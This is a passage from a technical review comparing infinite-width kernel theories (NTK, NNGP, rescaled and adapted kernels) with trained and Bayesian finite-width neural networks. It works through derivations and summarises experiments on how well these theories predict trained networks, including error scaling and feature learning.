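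Unfinished training is a more likely explanation. Under a fixed kernel, the training error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue λ. The one-layer networks used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples at each step, with a learning rate of 0.002 for 3,000 passes through the data. If the loss is the mean squared error over each batch, the fraction of the initial error that remains is about

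e^(−12λ/B),

where 12 is 2 × 0.002 × 3,000.

The kernel's test error implies that at least some eigenvalues are about 0.004 or smaller. Because the labels come from the kernel, its mean squared error of 0.063² ≈ 0.004 estimates the variance left at one input after observing the labels at all the others. The harmonic mean of the eigenvalues can't exceed the average of this variance over the training inputs. At λ = 0.004, 95% of the initial error remains with batches of one example, and more remains with larger batches. Reducing the error to 5% of its initial value would take about 190,000 passes. This calculation assumes that the networks had the scaling for which the paper derives its kernel.

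The theorem the experiment was meant to test assumes an infinitesimally small learning rate, but it describes the network at the end of training, which takes longer to reach with smaller steps. The rate of 0.002 was also much lower than stability required. With full batches and the paper's settings, gradient descent on a fixed kernel would have been stable at learning rates up to at least 0.2.

The network's random initial output adds to the problem. Arora and colleagues shrink it with their small multiplier, but Liu and colleagues report no such step, so their trained network keeps most of it along the slow eigenvectors. They don't report the training error, which would show how much of the gap comes from incomplete fitting.

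Two further arguments in the paper are weaker. Adding a second hidden layer lowered the network's error by 7%, while the results of the corresponding kernels changed by between −0.1% and +3.4%. But the two-layer networks were trained for 6,000 passes instead of 3,000, so longer training may explain the improvement. The paper also treats the NNGP kernel's good results as a warning sign, because this kernel describes untrained networks, which have learned nothing. But regression with the NNGP kernel uses the labels, just as training the output layer does.

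A fairer test for a network that hasn't finished training would stop the kernel's gradient descent after the same number of steps. Zhou and colleagues make this comparison in the 2026 theorem and experiment described earlier. The theorem covers tanh and the logistic function. For stochastic gradient descent, they bound the expected mean squared gap after T steps by a constant times d(ηT)⁵/H + η, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on depth. The second term comes from the random choice of examples and can be reduced by lowering the learning rate η, but not by adding neurons.

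### Bayesian networks with the arcsine kernel

Comparing finite and infinite Bayesian networks removes gradient descent as a factor. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, uses a small two-layer example to show that finite networks, whose kernel can adapt to the data, have an advantage over infinite ones when the model doesn't match the data.

Yao, Yacoby and colleagues (2022, *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width…*) tested this idea with erf and ReLU networks of one hidden layer. For erf, the infinite network is Gaussian process regression with the arcsine kernel. The finite networks had between 2 and 200 neurons, and they approximated the posteriors of these networks with long sampling runs. For each setting, they drew 200 functions from Gaussian processes with squared-exponential, arcsine or ReLU kernels. Each dataset had one input dimension,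 21 noisy training points and 100 test points.

When the functions came from the network's own limiting kernel, the finite networks did worse than the infinite one and approached its accuracy as they widened. On average they could not outperform it, for the same reason that no predictor could beat the kernel in the 2025 study. When the functions came from a different kernel, or from the same kernel with different weight variances, narrow networks did better than the infinite one. Their advantage grew with the mismatch and shrank as the networks widened. Narrow networks also did better on the real datasets, except the Boston house prices dataset.

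Yao and colleagues attribute the advantage to narrow random networks producing a greater variety of functions. They wrote each function as a sum of cosines and found that narrow networks produced large coefficients more often than the Gaussian process did. To test the explanation, they removed the high frequencies from the networks' prior. This made predictions worse, and with enough filtering the erf networks lost their advantage.

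The synthetic experiment may exaggerate the benefit of finite width. Its weight variances stayed fixed within each comparison, whereas a user of the arcsine kernel would normally fit them to the data, as Williams proposed. Where the only mismatch was in those variances, fitting them could remove much of it. (The paper prints the arcsine formula without one of the 2s under the root. Its finite networks do converge to the infinite prediction, so the experiments probably used the correct version.)

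### Whether trained features cluster as the kernel predicts

When a classifier trains past the point of zero training error, the hidden outputs for inputs of the same class tend to draw together. This is part of a pattern called neural collapse. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, asked whether kernels reproduce it. They measured

NC1 = (variance of the features within classes) / (variance between class means).

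A smaller ratio means tighter clusters. The ratio depends on the features only through their inner products, so one can compute it for any kernel. It is a narrow test of internal representation, since two different representations can have the same ratio.

In the main experiment, the inputs formed two Gaussian classes, with means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 0.25 in every coordinate. The trained network had one hidden layer of 500 erf neurons and no biases. For one-dimensional data, the arcsine kernel gives a ratio of about 0.008, compared with 0.0625 for the raw inputs. Saturation is a likely reason, because inputs far from zero put many neurons on the flat part of the error function, where differences within a class disappear.

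In 128 dimensions, with weights of variance 1/128, the formulas derived earlier give 0.107 for the arcsine kernel and 0.214 for the erf tangent kernel. Both exceed the raw inputs' 0.0625, so the random layer now widens each class relative to the distance between classes. The tangent kernel has the looser clusters, even though it is the kernel that describes training. Kothapalli and Tirer prove for one-dimensional data that the tangent kernel's features are no more collapsed than those of the NNGP kernel, and find the same in their higher-dimensional experiments.

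The theory of lazy training predicts this, because the hidden layer keeps its initial kernel. The trained network of width 500 departed from both fixed kernels when the data had more than 32 dimensions. An adapted kernel, which changes in response to the labels, moved in the same direction as the network on these well-separated classes. The adapted kernel failed on overlapping classes in 64 and 128 dimensions, where the network's ratio was almost twice the kernel's.

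### How quickly the error falls with more data

A kernel predictor can have lower test error than a trained network at one dataset size and higher error at another, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how fast the errors fall as the dataset grows. They fitted the test error with a power law n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples and a larger β means the error falls faster.

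The task was to tell dogs from horses in realistic images made by a generative model. The network was convolutional, with 64 channels in its first layer. The network and both versions of its tangent kernel all used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and the standard scaling, so all three would agree at infinite width. The last column below follows from the exponents.

| Predictor | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
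|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Empirical tangent kernel at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network's exponent stayed above the infinite kernel's under every change Vyas and colleagues tried within the usual range of settings. It was 0.294 with full-batch gradient descent, 0.310 without momentum and 0.292 without early stopping. Tripling the learning rate raised it to 0.333, and dividing the rate by ten lowered it to 0.262. The exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024, so it remained well above the kernel's even in a much wider network.

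When the number of training examples is fixed, the network's error does approach the infinite kernel's as the network widens. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell, then rose towards the infinite kernel's error, while the empirical kernel's error fell towards the same value. The rise was clearer in a second task, deciding whether a digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even, because its smaller training set of 1,000 images allowed widths up to 4,096. These networks therefore have their lowest error well before they reach the infinite-width limit.

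The kernel of the trained network explains part of the difference. Vyas and colleagues extracted the empirical tangent kernel after training and used it to fit 500 examples. It performed better the more data the network had trained on, which cannot happen with a fixed kernel. But the kernel extracted from a network trained on a fixed number of examples still had a worse exponent than a network trained on all the data.

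Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of when the exponent should change. Their model is a linear network built on the eigenfunctions of the initial tangent kernel, and training can change the weight of each feature. Each step uses fresh examples, so the exponent refers to training time t instead of the size of a fixed dataset. A number β now describes how well the target suits the initial kernel, and the loss of a lazy network falls as t^(−β). With feature learning, the theory predicts:

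- If β is above 1, the target lies in the kernel's function space and the exponent stays at β, though the loss may be lower by a constant factor.
- If β is below 1, the target lies outside that space and the exponent rises to 2β/(1 + β).

At β = 0.5, training 100 times as long divides a lazy network's loss by 10 and a feature-learning network's loss by about 22. The feature-learning network's loss falls faster because its kernel keeps growing as it trains on a hard target, which speeds up learning of the components it has not yet learned.

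The predicted exponents agreed well with networks of depth 4 and width 512 trained on functions on a circle, and with networks trained on a million generated images of digits. On a larger set of generated photographs, the networks at first followed the prediction, then improved faster than predicted. The circle experiments used ReLU and its powers, for which the kernel's eigenvalues fall as a power law. An erf kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. A target with a kink still lies outside the erf kernel's function space, so it would count as hard under the theory's distinction.

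Bordelon and colleagues also predict that if one model outperforms another under lazy training, it will still do so with feature learning, which would let researchers choose architectures by comparing kernels. The CIFAR-10 results of Arora and colleagues give a reason for caution, although they concern final accuracy rather than exponents. Without pooling, 21 layers is the worst of the five depths for the kernel but the best for the trained network.

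### Whether weak optimisers explain the gap

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes the usual explanation that kernels perform worse than trained networks because they cannot learn features. He argues that an infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature that training could produce, so the output layer only has to give the useful ones more weight. He attributes at least part of the gap to the optimiser, because the usual kernels model plain gradient descent, while practitioners mostly train with methods such as Adam, which adds momentum and adjusts the step size during training.

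Sernau derived a kernel method that follows a modified version of Adam. He tested finite-width versions in a six-layer transformer trained on web text for 40,000 steps, replacing the model's ordinary hidden layers with one of several alternatives. The kernel based on plain gradient descent did worse than a network whose first weight matrix stayed frozen. Feature learning can't explain this difference, because the frozen network can't learn features in that matrix either. The kernel based on Adam closely matched the frozen network's performance across a range of widths.

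This supports a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, *Why Feature Learning Doesn't Matter as Much as You Think*. The experiment shows that a better optimiser closes the gap between a kernel and a network with frozen features. The dispute is about the gap between frozen and fully trained features, and Sernau leaves whether the kernel can match a fully trained model to future work.

His theorem also concerns which functions the output layer can represent, and gives little information about how many examples the layer needs to learn them. That number can be far larger for a fixed kernel than for a trained network, as with the cubic targets discussed earlier.

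The image benchmarks limit how much of the gap between kernels and networks a weak optimiser can explain. Lee and colleagues computed their kernel predictions without an optimiser, by solving the regression equations directly, and the pooled network still outperformed the kernels when trained with plain gradient descent at a small learning rate. Vyas and colleagues trained the network and the kernels with the same optimiser, and the network's exponent remained higher with and without momentum.

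## Kernels corrected for finite width and learned features

The infinite-width kernels come from a limit in which the width H grows while the number of training examples n stays fixed. Many trained networks have at least as many examples as neurons per layer. The proportional regime, in which n and H grow at a fixed ratio n/H, describes such networks better. In this regime the fixed kernel is no longer exact, even for Bayesian networks with standard scaling.

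### Why more examples weaken the fixed kernel

Each entry of the empirical kernel K̂ has a small random error of order 1/√H, but regression uses the whole matrix, and errors in n² entries can add up. Without an output bias, H neurons give K̂ at most H nonzero eigenvalues. If there are twice as many examples as neurons, at least half the eigenvalues of K̂ are zero, while the arcsine kernel matrix K may have none that are zero.

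The labels also start to influence the hidden layer. Helias and colleagues explain this by comparing two terms in the logarithm of the Bayesian posterior. The first is a penalty on hidden layers whose kernel differs noticeably from K. Such layers are improbable under the prior because many of their H independent neurons would have to be unusual, so the penalty grows in proportion to H. The second term favors kernels that suit the labels, and it grows in proportion to n because it is a sum over examples. If H goes to infinity at fixed n, the penalty dominates and only the output weights respond to the labels. In the proportional regime the two terms have similar sizes, and the most probable kernel moves away from K.

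Theorists have corrected the kernel K in two ways. The first, the rescaled kernel, is K multiplied by a number fitted to the data. The second, the adapted kernel, allows each entry to change separately in response to the labels.

### Langevin training

Both corrections mostly describe Langevin training, which is gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. Each step changes the parameters θ by

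−η(γθ + ∇L) + √(2Tη) ξ,

where L is the squared loss, γ is the strength of the weight decay, and ξ is a fresh list of independent standard normal numbers. The temperature T sets the amount of noise. With small steps and enough time, the parameters visit each region of weight space with a probability density proportional to

exp(−L/T) · exp(−γ‖θ‖²/(2T)).

This is the Bayesian posterior for weights with prior variance T/γ and labels with noise variance σ² = T. Using a different γ in each layer gives each layer its own prior variance. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* that training might take too long to reach this distribution, but they find good evidence that in practice the network's outputs and pre-activations reach it about as fast as the loss settles.

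### One number for the whole kernel

Take one hidden layer of erf neurons with no output bias, so K is ω² times the arcsine kernel. For a given hidden layer, the outputs on the training inputs are Gaussian with covariance K̂. Their distribution over all random hidden layers follows from the average of exp(−½ tᵀK̂t), taken for every list t of n numbers. The random matrix K̂ therefore matters only through

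tᵀK̂t = (ω²/H) Σ_j (Σ_i t_i φ(u_j·x_i))².

The inner sum adds up one neuron's outputs over n examples. If this sum is approximately Gaussian over random draws of the input weights, then tᵀK̂t is a sum of H independent squared Gaussians, with total mean tᵀKt. The ratio q = tᵀK̂t / tᵀKt then has the same distribution for every t, that of a chi-squared variable with H degrees of freedom divided by H. The network's outputs are therefore distributed as if the random matrix K̂ were qK, where only the scalar q is random.

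For a linear activation function this is exact, and q is the squared length of the output weights divided by ω². Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky used the idea for deep linear networks in 2021. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* extended it to networks with one hidden layer and a general activation function, where it is approximate.

Before training, q is close to 1, with a density proportional to exp(−(H/2)(q − 1 − ln q)) when H is large. Multiplying this density by the probability of the labels under covariance qK + σ²I gives the posterior density of q. The most probable q minimizes

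S(q) = q − ln q + (1/H) [ ln det(qK + σ²I) + yᵀ(qK + σ²I)⁻¹y ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the equation for q. With A = qK + σ²I, it is

q = 1 − (1/H) [ tr(qKA⁻¹) − yᵀA⁻¹(qK)A⁻¹y ].

Without label noise this becomes

q = 1 − (n/H)(1 − s/q), where s = yᵀK⁻¹y/n.

The number s measures how large and irregular the labels are compared with functions drawn from the Gaussian process. It is large when similar inputs have very different labels. It averages 1 if the labels come from that process, in which case q is 1 for any ratio n/H.

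| n/H | q for s = 0.25 | q for s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.34 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 3.26 |

As n/H grows, q approaches s, which is also the value found by fitting the kernel's overall scale to the labels by maximum likelihood in Gaussian process regression. Rescaling the kernel therefore partly achieves what Williams proposed, which was to fit the weight variances to the data.

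Without label noise, q cancels from the mean prediction, like any constant factor in the kernel, but it multiplies the variance of the prediction. The expected squared error of one sampled network is the squared error of the mean prediction plus this variance, so rescaling the kernel can change a single network's error considerably. Rescaling doesn't change the average of many networks, so a target that needs about d³ examples under the fixed kernel still needs about d³. With label noise, rescaling has the same effect on the mean prediction as keeping the original kernel and changing the noise variance from σ² to σ²/q.

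### Tests on erf networks

In May 2026, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extended the rescaled kernel to deep networks and tested it. Their theory gives each of the L hidden layers its own number and multiplies the deep NNGP kernel by the product of all L. It assumes that the random fluctuations of each layer's kernel act on the outputs roughly as they would in a linear network. If the layers have equal widths and there is no noise, the numbers are all equal and satisfy

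q = 1 − (n/H)(1 − s/q^L).

When n = H, the total factor q^L is s^(L/(L+1)). For s = 0.25, the factor is 0.50 with one hidden layer and 0.28 with ten. So for a given s, deeper networks fit the scale of the labels more closely.

The main tests used erf networks with 200 neurons per layer, unit weight variances (before division by the layer's number of inputs), no biases and temperature 0.1. The task was to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in MNIST images. Baglioni and colleagues varied the number of examples and the number of hidden layers, and sampled the posterior with Langevin training and with a second, more exact method. They scored the theory with

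R² = 1 − (squared relative errors of the rescaled kernel) / (squared relative errors of the infinite-width kernel),

where both sums run over all the tested depths and dataset sizes. This differs from the usual R², because a score of 0 means that the theory is no better than the infinite-width kernel. The score was 0.993 for the training loss and 0.999 for the test error. A score of 0.999 means that the typical relative error of the rescaled kernel was about 3% of the infinite-width kernel's.

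The theory was less accurate on cars and planes from CIFAR-10, with a score of 0.955 for test error, so its typical error was 21% of the infinite-width kernel's. Averaged over MNIST, CIFAR-10 and random Gaussian inputs, the test score was 0.953 for erf networks and 0.970 for ReLU networks.

Using cross-entropy loss made little difference to how well the theory agreed with the trained networks. For erf networks trained on 500 images of clothing in ten classes, adding hidden layers raised the training accuracy from 93% to over 99% and lowered the test accuracy from 75% to 73.5%. The theory reproduced both trends.

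Baglioni and colleagues found two kinds of deviation when both the depth and the ratio n/H of examples to neurons per layer were large. In one, on random Gaussian inputs with n/H = 2.5, the predictions gradually worsened as layers were added, although for erf networks the error in the predicted test loss was at most 5–8%. With one hidden layer, the agreement stayed very good.

Baglioni and colleagues reported the other deviation for ReLU networks rather than erf networks. On CIFAR-10 at the same ratio and a lower temperature, the training and test errors of networks with six or more hidden layers suddenly fell well below the predictions. The errors first settled on a plateau that matched the theory and could stay there for millions of steps before dropping. Several sampling algorithms gave the same result, and the drop became sharper in larger networks with the same n/H. They know of no mechanism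 that explains it. In these networks, the rescaled kernel describes a long-lived temporary state instead of the final one.

For convolutional networks, the theory replaces the single number q with a matrix that changes how much different image positions contribute to the kernel, so it can also change the mean prediction. For a four-layer erf network that distinguishes pullovers from coats, the matrix reproduced much of the shift in the mean predictions for individual images.

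### A kernel that responds to the labels

The adapted kernel drops the assumption that only the scale of K̂ can change. Let C be the most probable hidden-layer kernel given the labels, and let φ_i be one neuron's output on training input i. The equations of Helias and colleagues can be written as

C(x_i, x_j) = ω² · (average of φ_i φ_j over a new distribution of input weights).

The new distribution is the original Gaussian multiplied by

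exp( (ω²/2H) [ (Σ_i p_i φ_i)² − Σ_i Σ_j φ_i φ_j B_ij ] ),

where B = (C + σ²I)⁻¹ and p = By, and then normalized.

The labels enter through p, where p_i is the mean remaining error on example i divided by σ². The first term in the exponent makes a neuron more likely if its outputs correlate with the remaining errors. The second term makes large outputs less likely, especially in patterns that the kernel doesn't already cover.

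The equations are self-consistent because C determines p, p determines the distribution of neurons, and that distribution determines C. One can start from the NNGP kernel and repeat the cycle until nothing changes, but this may not converge. If H goes to infinity with n fixed, the exponent vanishes, the weights keep their original distribution, and C is again the arcsine kernel times ω².

In a linear network with labels of ±1, the label term makes inputs with the same label more similar and inputs with different labels less similar. Each entry of the kernel changes by only about 1/H, but the changes follow the pattern yyᵀ/H, whose largest eigenvalue is ‖y‖²/H = n/H. In the proportional regime, n/H doesn't shrink as the network grows.

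### An erf network and a cubic target

A cubic target in one hidden direction shows what adaptation can add. Let the inputs be standard normal in d dimensions and let the target be

y = (m³ − 3m)/√6, with m = w*·x,

where w* is an unknown direction of length 1. The input weights have prior variance 1/d, and ω² is 1. Write ρ = u·w* for a neuron's overlap with the hidden direction. A random neuron has an overlap of about 1/√d.

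The target has no linear part, so a neuron can correlate with it only through its own cubic part. If the rest of its weight vector has length 1, the average of y·erf(u·x) has magnitude

0.92 ρ³ / (3 + 2ρ²)^(3/2).

The sum Σ_i p_i φ_i requires the remaining errors. As long as n is well below d³, the fixed kernel treats the cubic target almost as noise, and p_i is about y_i/(σ² + 0.04). The 0.04 is the contribution that the arcsine kernel's cubic and higher terms make to the diagonal. Leaving out the second term in the exponent and the sampling noise, the logarithm of a neuron's probability density changes with ρ as

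−dρ²/2 + (0.42/H) · (n/(σ² + 0.04))² · ρ⁶/(3 + 2ρ²)³.

The first term is the prior's penalty for a large overlap, and the second is the effect of the labels. For a typical random neuron, ρ⁶ is about 1/d³ and the labels have almost no effect. For a neuron with ρ near 1.7, however, the two terms balance when

n ≈ 9.8 (σ² + 0.04) √(dH).

With more examples than this, aligned neurons become more probable than unaligned ones. The aligned neurons then contribute to C, which makes the kernel more sensitive to the hidden direction and reduces the remaining errors until the equations balance.

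For d = 100, H = 10,000 and σ² = 0.1, the threshold is about 1,400 examples. This estimate is rough, because with so few examples a neuron can align with chance patterns in the data. With the same noise, the fixed arcsine kernel would need about 680,000 examples to learn half of the target. The threshold grows as √H, so any fixed training set falls below it once the network is wide enough, which is how the fixed-kernel limit arises. Under mean-field scaling, with the temperature lowered in proportion, the factor √H disappears and sampling noise determines the threshold instead.

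The rescaled kernel does not capture this effect because it approximates the sum Σ_i t_i φ(u·x_i) as Gaussian for every t. When t is proportional to the labels, the sum contains a term in ρ³, where ρ is a Gaussian variable. This term has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the neurons that learn the target are in those tails.

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tested similar equations on ReLU networks with 512 neurons. The label was the product of a few of the inputs, each 1 or −1, and the network had to learn which ones. In Langevin-trained networks, the part of the output that matched the target stayed near zero until the training set reached a critical size, then rose abruptly, whereas the fixed kernel predicted only a smooth rise.

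The self-consistent equations predicted roughly where the jump occurred but underestimated how fast the test error fell afterwards. Göring and colleagues attribute this to competition between neurons. Neurons that start slightly better aligned learn faster and reduce the shared error, which leaves less for the others to learn, so a few neurons specialise while most stay near their initial weights. The equations omit this competition because they treat all neurons as independent draws from one distribution. Giving each input coordinate its own weight variance, determined self-consistently, made the theory agree quantitatively with the networks. That correction suits a target that depends on a few coordinates, but it would help much less with a hidden direction spread over all of them, as w* could be.

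### When rescaling is enough

Because the rescaled kernel succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, researchers dispute how much adaptation matters. Baglioni and colleagues argue that rescaling should be the baseline for any theory of feature learning, because comparing a theory only with the infinite-width kernel can make directional changes look more important than they are. They also tested ReLU networks with four hidden layers under μP, the deep version of mean-field scaling. After training on 1,000 images of cars and planes, the last hidden layer had a clear block structure, in which images of the same class were much more similar to each other than to images of the other class. The rescaled kernel has no such blocks, yet it predicted the test error well.

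The explanation is that nearly all of the improvement under μP came from a smaller variance of the output. These networks had a much lower test error than under standard scaling, but the errors of their mean predictions were similar. This is evidence that rescaling is enough to account for the average test error on these image tasks, even though the block structure shows that the hidden layer does not keep its original kernel.

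Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, predict how the kernels of deep nonlinear networks adapt to the target, which rescaling theories cannot do. They find that adaptation is strongest slightly away from the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases. Rubin, Ringel and colleagues, in *A Unified Approach to Feature Learning in Bayesian Neural Networks*, derive both the rescaling and adaptation theories from one calculation and identify cases that only adaptation captures.

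Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reconciliation in *From Kernels to Features*, with a framework that covers standard scaling, mean-field scaling and everything between them. They find that in linear networks, adaptation affects the mean output in the same way as an effective rescaling. For other properties of linear networks, and for nonlinear networks, the adapted kernel captures directional changes that a single scale factor cannot.

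A short argument shows why linear networks are special. Without noise, prediction with the adapted kernel is C(x, X)C⁻¹y. In a linear network, each hidden neuron's average output at a new input x is a weighted sum of its outputs at the training inputs, with the weights k(x, X)K⁻¹ of ordinary kernel regression. So C(x, X) = k(x, X)K⁻¹C on average, and

C(x, X) C⁻¹ y = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y.

C cancels from the mean prediction, just as q did, however the labels affect the hidden layer. With erf neurons, C does not cancel, because the hidden output at a new input is no longer a weighted sum of the hidden outputs at the training inputs. An adapted kernel can then change the mean prediction, which is necessary for learning the cubic target from fewer examples.

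Rubin and colleagues also find that the most probable kernel is enough under mean-field scaling, while standard scaling needs further corrections. The equation for q shows why in a linear network without noise. Using only the most probable kernel, with the simple large-width form of its prior, gives q = 1 + (n/H)(s/q), which omits the term −n/H. If n = H and the labels come from the network's own Gaussian process, this gives q = 1.62 instead of 1. Mean-field scaling makes the initial outputs so small that s is of order H, which makes the missing term negligible.

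The disagreement is therefore partly about which quantity to predict and partly about the targets. When the fixed kernel already learns most of the target, as it does for simple pairs of image classes, the mean prediction has little error left to remove and the variance dominates. When the target has a hidden direction that the kernel learns slowly, the mean prediction has to change. Baglioni and colleagues accept that such tasks may exist. They expect fully connected networks to show richer adaptation when the number of examples grows faster than the width, and cite theoretical work in which a network needs a number of examples quadratic in its size to specialise on a random teacher.

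Rescaling also takes less computation. For 1,000 examples, an adapted kernel has about 500,000 distinct entries per layer, which must all be solved for together, while a rescaled kernel has one unknown per layer. Ringel and colleagues warn that solving a theory's equations can take more computation than training the network it describes.

### What carries over to plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent has no noise and often no weight decay, so it doesn't sample from the posterior. Under standard scaling at infinite width, it follows the tangent kernel instead of the NNGP kernel when all layers are trained, so a value of q calculated for the arcsine kernel doesn't directly apply to networks trained this way. Baglioni and colleagues cite earlier work in which Bayesian networks at low temperature performed about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, but networks that perform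 equally well can still make different predictions.

One result does carry over if gradient descent includes weight decay and reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Write the output as (1/√H) Σ_j v_j φ(u_j·x), and let γ be the decay on the output weights. At such a point, γv_j equals the sum over examples of φ(u_j·x_i)/√H times the label minus the output. Substituting this into the network gives

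f(x) = K̂(x, X) (K̂ + γI)⁻¹ y,

where K̂ is now the kernel of the trained hidden layer. This is exact at any width and for any activation function. The trained network is a kernel predictor, but its kernel has already adapted to the labels. The formula doesn't give K̂ in advance, because the final hidden layer depends on the starting weights and on the path that training took.

For the cubic target, a neuron in Langevin training has to pass through intermediate overlaps where the prior's penalty outweighs the effect of the labels. At the threshold for d = 100, the least likely of these overlaps is about a hundred million times less probable than zero overlap. Near the threshold this barrier grows exponentially with d, so the posterior may favour aligned neurons long before training produces them. Plain gradient descent without weight decay has no such penalty to overcome, and is slow only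 because the pull towards w* starts out so weak. An equilibrium theory can predict how many examples make feature learning favourable, but not how many training steps it takes.

### Theories of a kernel that changes during training

Dynamical theories follow the kernel through gradient descent itself. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan developed one for wide networks of any depth in *Self-consistent dynamical field theory of kernel evolution in wide neural networks* (2022). One hidden layer is enough to show the mechanism. Write the network with mean-field scaling as

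f(x) = (1/(cH)) Σ_j v_j φ(u_j·x),

where the constant c sets the strength of feature learning, and multiply the learning rate by c²H to keep the speed of training fixed. For each neuron, let s_i be the pre-activation on example i, and let r_i be the network's error there. Gradient flow then gives

ds_i/dt = −ηc Σ_k r_k v φ′(s_k) x_k·x_i,

dv/dt = −ηc Σ_k r_k φ(s_k).

The tangent kernel at any time is an average over the neurons as they are at that moment:

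Θ_t(x_i, x_k) = average of φ(s_i)φ(s_k) + (x_i·x_k) · average of v²φ′(s_i)φ′(s_k).

The errors r follow the usual equation, dr/dt = −ηΘ_t r, with this changing kernel Θ_t. The neurons interact only through these errors. At infinite width, the averages are no longer random, so the kernel follows a predictable path. As c goes to zero, the neurons stop moving and the kernel becomes the fixed tangent kernel.

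Such a theory describes the whole course of training, including early stopping, plateaus and the order in which a network learns different parts of a target. An equilibrium theory cannot describe these because it does not include time. However, the theory that does include time requires a lot of computation. In deeper networks, its equations link the hidden outputs for every pair of examples at every pair of times. For 1,000 examples and 100 time steps, this means ten billion entries per layer.

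Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, describe the end of training instead of its whole course. In an infinite-width limit with feature learning, they derive one adapted kernel for Bayesian networks and another for gradient flow with weight decay, and show that the final prediction in each case is kernel regression with the adapted kernel. For a network with one hidden layer trained to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, both adapted kernels outperformed the fixed ones and closely matched the kernels of trained finite networks. Weight decay makes it possible to predict the final network without following its training, because it removes the initial function's contribution to the final prediction. Without weight decay, that contribution can persist, and predicting the final network generally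 requires following the dynamics from the start.
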